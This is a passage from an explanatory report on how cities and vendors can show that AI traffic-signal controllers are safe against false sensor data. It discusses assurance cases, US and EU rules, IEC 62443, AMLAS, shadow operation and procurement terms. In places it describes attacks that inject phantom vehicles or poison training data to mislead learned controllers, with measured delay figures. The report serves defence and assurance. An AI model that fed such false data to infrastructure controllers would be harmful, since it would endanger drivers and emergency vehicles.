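A traffic centre that reconnects everything at once takes a similar risk. Staff could instead keep the lights on the fixed-time plan while the live controller only makes recommendations, and compare those recommendations with camera footage. If the recommendations look sensible through a full rush hour, staff could hand over a few junctions first, preferably ones where a mistake wouldn't block a main road or a hospital entrance.

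Staff would also need to remove the false readings from the forecaster's training data, so that they don't poison the next version.

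## How cities and vendors show that a system is safe enough to deploy

Fallback plans limit the harm after an attack has begun. Before a city lets a controller run its traffic lights, it also needs reason to think that an attack would do only tolerable harm. Engineers in fields such as rail and aviation set out their reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

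Average performance is poor evidence for that argument. The learned controller in Cologne kept the average wait at 5.3 seconds with honest reports, but the wait rose to 27.2 seconds when an attacker added 20 phantom vehicles per lane on one approach. If such an attack lasted one hour a year, the yearly average would be

(8,759 × 5.3 + 1 × 27.2) / 8,760 = 5.3025 seconds

A city that compared only yearly averages would miss an hour in which drivers waited five times as long as usual. An assurance case therefore has to name a harm, set a limit on it and describe the attacker against whom the limit holds. Testers can check such a claim, unlike a general claim that a controller is "robust". For example, they can check whether the average wait stays below 38.9 seconds, the figure under Cologne's fixed-time plan, when the data for one approach includes 20 phantom vehicles per lane.

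### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most relevant official advice is the guidance that CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to question its output.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job, and what it means for data and vendors.
3. Set up governance and testing.
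4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, operators should first ask whether an established tool would meet the need. For traffic signals, one such tool is MaxPressure, the simple queue-comparing rule that worked better than learned controllers when sensors made random errors. A vendor of a learned controller should be able to show what the controller adds over such a tool.

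CISA recommends testing a system first on equipment built for that purpose, where quick, simple trials can eliminate bad versions. More realistic trials follow, with real hardware connected but no live process. The system should move into live operation for further tests only after both stages.

Human oversight is harder to apply to traffic signals. The agencies want operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. But the Cologne controller makes a decision every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day at one junction, too many for an engineer to approve. CISA also suggests using safety thresholds and second sensors to trigger human intervention. This is more practical for signals because an engineer can approve the limits in advance, and a person needs to intervene only when the system reaches one.

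Operators should also log the AI's inputs and decisions under an identity that no other machine or user shares. They should know how the system's number of false alarms compares with the number of real events. For a city-sized network, that calculation gave one real alarm in about 630.

To prepare for failures, the guidance calls for a way to bypass or replace the AI, thresholds for returning to ordinary automation, and an incident plan that covers attacks on the AI itself. CISA adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

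The guidance is sensible but general, and following it is voluntary. Its one worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures. The requirements include 25 percent less downtime and few false alarms, but no test with falsified sensor readings, so a vendor could meet all of them with a system that is easily misled by false data. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

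### NIST's unfinished profiles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on April 7, 2026. A profile applies NIST's general framework for AI risk to one field, which in this case includes energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

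The profile should help operators turn their needs into requirements that vendors can act on. Sheh and Stanley particularly emphasize resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life, and systems that lose performance gradually and fail safely. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that is hardened against hostile inputs and checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it.

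They also list deterministic behaviour, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A learned signal controller can meet that requirement and still respond badly to a combination of queues that nobody tested. The two-page note sets no tests or pass marks, and no draft of the profile appears to have followed by early December 2026.

A second NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, is further along. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller one for 2026 (Collins, 2025, *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*). It isn't binding either, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use it to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care, so a city that ignored it might have to justify that decision in court.

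NIST also plans to revise its advice on responding to incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the new advice could include one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse and malfunctions. A traffic centre would need both from the start, since it may not know for days which kind of incident it is dealing with.

### Traffic lights under the EU AI Act

The European Union has binding rules. Its AI Act puts special duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), from May, give examples:

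| System | High-risk in the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Gives some road users priority at lights and exchanges data with them | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes | No |
| Predicts road maintenance needs, as one precaution among several | No |
| Senses pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |

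On this reading, a forecaster that automatically changes signal timings would probably count as part of a high-risk system. A tool like Boston's, whose advice an engineer accepts or rejects, probably would not. A navigation app most likely would not count either, although a false delay shown in an app can send thousands of drivers onto the wrong road.

The European Commission explains that a malfunction in the system that gives some users priority could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. Gridlock and obstructed ambulances are the main danger from phantom queues, since the conflict monitor already prevents crossing traffic from getting green lights at the same time.

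The draft came out two months before the law changed. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance or efficiency are not safety components, but a system still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety.

A vendor could argue that its signal controller only shortens queues, and that separate hardware handles safety. The draft guidelines give this some support, since under them assessors should consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. The argument is weak for a junction on the way to a hospital, because a conflict monitor does not stop a queue from blocking an ambulance. It is stronger for an isolated junction with a strict limit on how long traffic on any road can be kept waiting.

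The European Commission excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, but includes AI that spots abnormal behaviour in infrastructure when that behaviour could lead directly to physical harm. A tool that detects false data, such as phantom vehicles, is hard to classify because it arguably fits both descriptions.

The final guidelines could settle some of this, but they do not appear to be out yet. They will not be binding, although national authorities will probably follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

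### Who has to comply, and when

Under the draft, these duties apply only if an EU country has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate law on resilience. Many small towns will probably never receive that status. A city that has it may prefer to keep it secret, which it can do by requiring every bidder to meet the high-risk rules.

The rules for these systems apply from December 2, 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A city that installed a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model on new traffic data would count as a significant design change and end the exemption early.

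Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the technical standards being ready. Most of the standards aren't ready. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. A vendor that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to work out for itself how much resistance to attack is enough.

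The Act requires risk management, good training data, technical records, logs and human oversight. It also requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. For critical infrastructure, however, the company that supplies the system normally assesses its own compliance. The law therefore requires evidence, but a city that wants an independent check of that evidence will have to arrange it itself.

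### Cybersecurity duties in the EU

Two other EU laws deal with the computers and networks around the model. The NIS2 Directive covers many road authorities that control traffic, operators of intelligent transport systems, and larger utilities. These organizations must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Each country applies the directive through its own law and can choose to cover local governments more widely.

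The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and most of their other duties start on December 11, 2027. Products will then need secure default settings, which should rule out a shared factory password like the one on Denver's crosswalk buttons.

Since July, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so vendors don't have to prove the same thing twice. But a signal controller with no known software flaw can still give a green light to cars that don't exist if it receives false reports of them. A city should therefore check whether the vendor's evidence covers false reports as well as patches and passwords.

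### Which US rules bind cities

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and no federal rule appears to require a city to test its signal controllers against false data. The broadest new duty, under a 2022 law called CIRCIA, will be to report incidents after they happen.

CISA's proposed rule would give covered organisations 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They would also have to preserve records, which would help because missing evidence makes traffic incidents hard to diagnose. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. The final version went to the White House budget office for review on October 1, 2026, and creates no duties until it takes effect, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027,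 according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so they may never start if a city mistakes an attack for a broken detector. The 2024 proposal covered local governments with at least 50,000 residents. Suisun City, which lost its emergency dispatch network in August, is below that threshold, with about 30,000 residents.

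| Rule or guidance | Whom it affects | Force in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National manual on signs and signals | Agencies responsible for public roads | Binding, but covers what the lights display, not the data behind them |
| Systems engineering analysis | Traffic technology projects that use federal highway money | Binding |
| Risk assessment every five years, including computer systems | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Binding |
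| Security standards for the bulk power grid | Owners of major grid equipment, including some city utilities | Binding |
| CIRCIA incident reports | Larger local governments, if the final rule follows the proposal | Not yet in effect |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Any operator | Voluntary |
| NIST's AI profiles | Any organisation | Voluntary and unfinished |

The second row is probably the easiest place to add a test for false data. A city already has to analyse its requirements and alternatives to receive the money, and that analysis could include a question about hostile inputs without a new system of inspections. States can also impose their own rules.

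### IEC 62443 and the equipment around the model

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Its parts assign different duties to the system's operator, installer and component manufacturers.

The operator first divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment that need similar protection. The links between zones are called conduits, and the operator controls what can pass through each one. In a traffic network, each junction cabinet could be a zone, and the management centre could be another. The Michigan network that Ghena and colleagues tested had no such controls, so an intruder at one junction could send commands to all the others.

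Each zone then gets a target security level from 1 to 4:

| Level | Protects against |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation |

The operator compares the target level with the level the equipment can support and the level the finished installation achieves. The last two may differ. For example, a controller capable of level 2 will not achieve it if the installer leaves the factory password in place.

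The requirements include identifying users, limiting what they can do, protecting data from alteration and restoring service. Meeting them can keep an intruder out of the computer that collects vehicle reports, but it can't show that a properly identified car is reporting its true position. The argument therefore also has to cover how the model responds to false reports.

### AMLAS and the model itself

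Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021 as a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. (The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems.) It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. For a signal controller, they might work like this:

1. Define the model's role and list the dangers it could contribute to, such as a queue across a hospital entrance.
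2. Turn those dangers into requirements for the model. "Don't block the hospital" might become "give this approach a green light within 90 seconds of a queue reaching the marker".
3. Show that the training data match the requirements. The set should include days with crashes, stadium crowds and dead sensors.
4. Record how the engineers trained the model and why they chose that design.
5. Verify the trained model with data that its developers didn't use.
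6. Show that it still meets the requirements after installation, with real sensors and real delays.

Most of the method's published examples use supervised learning, where engineers train a model on data with known answers. The method therefore suits a forecaster better than an RL signal controller, which gets its data from a simulator and whose decisions affect the data it receives next. In stage 3, the engineers would have to show that the simulator produces realistic queues, including those that form after a bad decision.

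AMLAS helps expose gaps in a safety argument, but it doesn't set a passing score. If the stage 2 requirements assume that reports are honest, a vendor can complete all six stages without testing how the system responds to a phantom car.

### An assurance case for one signal controller

Suppose a city wants to install an RL signal controller like the one in Cologne at a junction near a hospital. Its main claim might be:

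*If an attacker controls the vehicle reports from only one approach and adds no more than 20 phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait will stay below that of the fixed-time plan, no road will have a red light for more than two minutes, and no queue will block the hospital entrance.*

The limits here are illustrative, except for the comparison with the fixed plan. The table lists the hazards and how much of the evidence today's methods can supply.

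| Hazard | Evidence the city needs | Available today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing traffic gets green together | Test of the conflict monitor, with the controller disconnected | Yes |
| One road stays red too long | Proof that a timer outside the model enforces the limit | Yes |
| Phantom cars delay everyone else | Simulated attacks by testers who know the model and its defences | Partly, for the attacks they try |
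| A queue blocks the hospital entrance | Simulation of the surrounding streets, checked against local counts | Partly, if the simulator is realistic |
| An intruder falsifies reports from every approach | Security assessment of the computer that collects them | Partly, since testers can miss flaws |
| A false-data detector misses a new kind of attack | Tests against adaptive attackers | Weakly |
| A retrained model behaves differently | The same tests on every new version | Yes, at a cost |

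The strongest evidence concerns the simplest parts. For example, suppose the junction has four phases. A timer outside the model limits each green to 30 seconds, a change of phase takes 3 seconds, and the controller must serve every other phase once before repeating any. The longest possible red is then

3 × (30 + 3) = 99 seconds

This is below the two-minute limit whatever the vehicle reports contain, and engineers can prove that without understanding the neural network. The drawback is less flexibility on days when one road needs a longer green light.

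The limit on the average wait is harder to support. In Cologne, the average wait stayed below the fixed plan's in every tested attack from one approach, but not when an attacker could alter every reading. The claim therefore depends on keeping intruders out of the computer that collects the reports, so the safety argument needs the security assessment as much as the tests on the model.

The Cologne study provides no evidence about the hospital entrance, because the simulation covered only the junction. The city would have to add the neighbouring streets to the simulation and run the attacks again.

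Evidence about one trained controller also may not apply to another. Saleh and colleagues trained five extra controllers, and all five held up better under attack than the original. A city that tested one of those five and then installed the original would have underestimated the harm an attack could cause.

### How to test against an adaptive attacker

Testers might be tempted to run a large number of random attacks and count the failures. If 299 such attacks all fail to break a limit, the testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of attacks of that kind would succeed:

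0.99^299 = 0.0495

But a real attacker chooses false reports deliberately. If one in 10,000 possible false reports would block the hospital entrance, an attacker with a surrogate model may find it, while a test of 299 random reports would miss it 97 percent of the time.

The testers should therefore search for the worst attack, with full access to the model and any detector. They should also try simple attacks, because always reporting the longest queue did more damage in Cologne than attacks that used a surrogate. They should keep searching until the harm levels off, if longer searches keep finding worse attacks, as in Zhang's test of a forecaster. Training a model against a known attack does not by itself show that the model is safe, since that protection often failed when Zhang changed the kind of attack.

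One successful attack disproves the claim, but even a careful search that fails shows only that these testers didn't find an attack in the time they had. The assurance case should therefore record how long they searched and what they knew.

A vendor's own staff know the system best, but they have a reason to stop testing once it passes. The city could pay an outside team whose fee doesn't depend on the result, and let it choose attacks that the developers haven't seen.

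### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the new controller receives live data and makes recommendations while the old system runs the lights. This shows whether the controller can handle real sensors, missing readings and busy networks, without putting any driver at risk.

A trial in which the controller only makes recommendations while the old plan runs the lights doesn't directly show how much delay the controller would cause. Suppose the controller recommends a green light for the northern approach, but the old plan keeps that approach red. The northern queue keeps growing, so the controller recommends the same thing again. If it had been in charge, the queue would have cleared and its next decision would have been different. To estimate the delay, a city could copy the live queues into a simulator every few minutes and let the controller run the simulated lights from there.

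The same arrangement lets engineers safely test how the system responds to false data. They could add phantom vehicles to the copy's input during a real rush hour and watch what it does, without changing the real lights or misleading drivers.

The trial has to last long enough to include unusual days. If serious crashes happen at random about once a month, a 30-day trial has a 37 percent chance of including none. For a 90-day trial, that chance is 5 percent.

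Monitoring should continue after the controller takes over. Boston's engineers reviewed every change that Google's tool suggested, yet they later reversed the changes at about a third of the locations. A city should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw a controller. For the junction near the hospital, the conditions might be:

- The timer that limits red lights fails its monthly test.
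- A camera repeatedly shows an empty lane where the reports describe a long queue, and staff can't explain why within a day.
- The vendor installs a new version of the model that has not passed the attack tests.
- Someone publishes an attack that breaks one of the limits in the claim.
- The average wait exceeds that of the fixed plan for a week, with or without an attack.

The fourth condition may be the hardest to apply, because the city would be switching off a system that still appears to work normally.

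### What to put in the contract

A city has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract. CISA advises operators to ask how a product uses AI, where its models run and what software it contains. The vendor should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. The operator should control whether the vendor may train on the operator's data and should be able to switch AI features off. It should also ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

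Past failures suggest some further terms:

- Each device arrives with its own password, and changing it doesn't stop the vendor's software from working, as happened with one type of radio in Michigan.
- The city may attack a test copy of the system with false reports and publish the results, after giving the vendor time to fix any flaws.
- The vendor announces every new version of the model in advance and supplies the old one for comparison.
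- The city owns its logs, including individual vehicle reports, and can export them without the vendor's help.
- After an incident, each supplier must give investigators its records within a fixed number of hours.

A vendor's promise to follow industry standards is not enough to show that a system is safe to deploy. The manufacturer of the Michigan controllers said it had followed the industry standard, but that standard didn't cover security.

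The last term matters most when several companies supply parts of one system. In the EU, the amended AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies whose models, tools or services the system uses. For traffic and utility systems, this duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules. Under the agreement, those companies must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The city won't automatically be a party to the agreement, so it may still need its own right to see the records.

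### Should assurance be compulsory for small cities?

Voluntary advice has often failed to get even the simplest measures adopted. The Federal Highway Administration repeated known precautions for signal networks in 2014, but Denver still had crosswalk buttons with a factory password in 2026. The people who would suffer most from an attack, such as a patient in an ambulance passing through town, also have no say in what the city buys.

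The main objection to a full assurance case is its cost. If one cost $150,000 (an invented figure), a town with ten signals would pay $15,000 per signal, while London would pay about $23 for each of its 6,400 signal-controlled sites.

The benefit to drivers could still exceed the cost of the assurance case. If 10,000 vehicles a day pass through each of ten junctions, and the new controller saves each vehicle five seconds per junction, the total saving is about 139 vehicle-hours a day. At $30 an hour, that is worth about $4,200 a day, so the benefit would exceed the cost in 36 days. But the savings would go to drivers, so they wouldn't help a town with a fixed budget pay for the assurance case.

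Sharing the work would reduce the cost. A vendor could produce the general part of the safety argument once, and a state or regional agency could check it on behalf of every town that buys the product. Each town would then need only local evidence, such as a simulation of its own streets. This evidence is necessary because equipment that works in one place may not work in another. For example, the repair system MDRC made travel times longer in an unfamiliar part of Hangzhou until it had some local data.

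A second objection is that the methods aren't ready. Nobody knows how to prove that a controller resists every adaptive attack, so if a law required that proof, vendors could supply only paperwork. The EU's missing standards show that even the less ambitious requirements are hard to write.

Regulating only AI would also miss some of the risk. Engineers wrote I-SIG's planning rule by hand, so the AI Act's definition of AI probably wouldn't cover it, yet one phantom car raised delay by 68 percent. A town might even choose such a system to avoid the paperwork. It would make more sense to regulate any controller that acts on live reports from outside the city's network, whether or not it uses AI.

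The evidence supports compulsory rules for measures that are well understood and cost little per junction, such as unique passwords, a conflict monitor, a maximum red time that false data can't change, and a fixed-time plan that staff have practised using. An inspector can check these in an afternoon. A full assurance case that includes tests with adaptive attacks is easier to justify where a controller serves a hospital route or runs many linked junctions, whatever the size of the city.

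A city's population is a poor guide to whether it needs protection. Attackers knocked the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, offline in July. The city has fewer than 2,000 residents, so its water system is probably below the threshold for the federal risk assessments.
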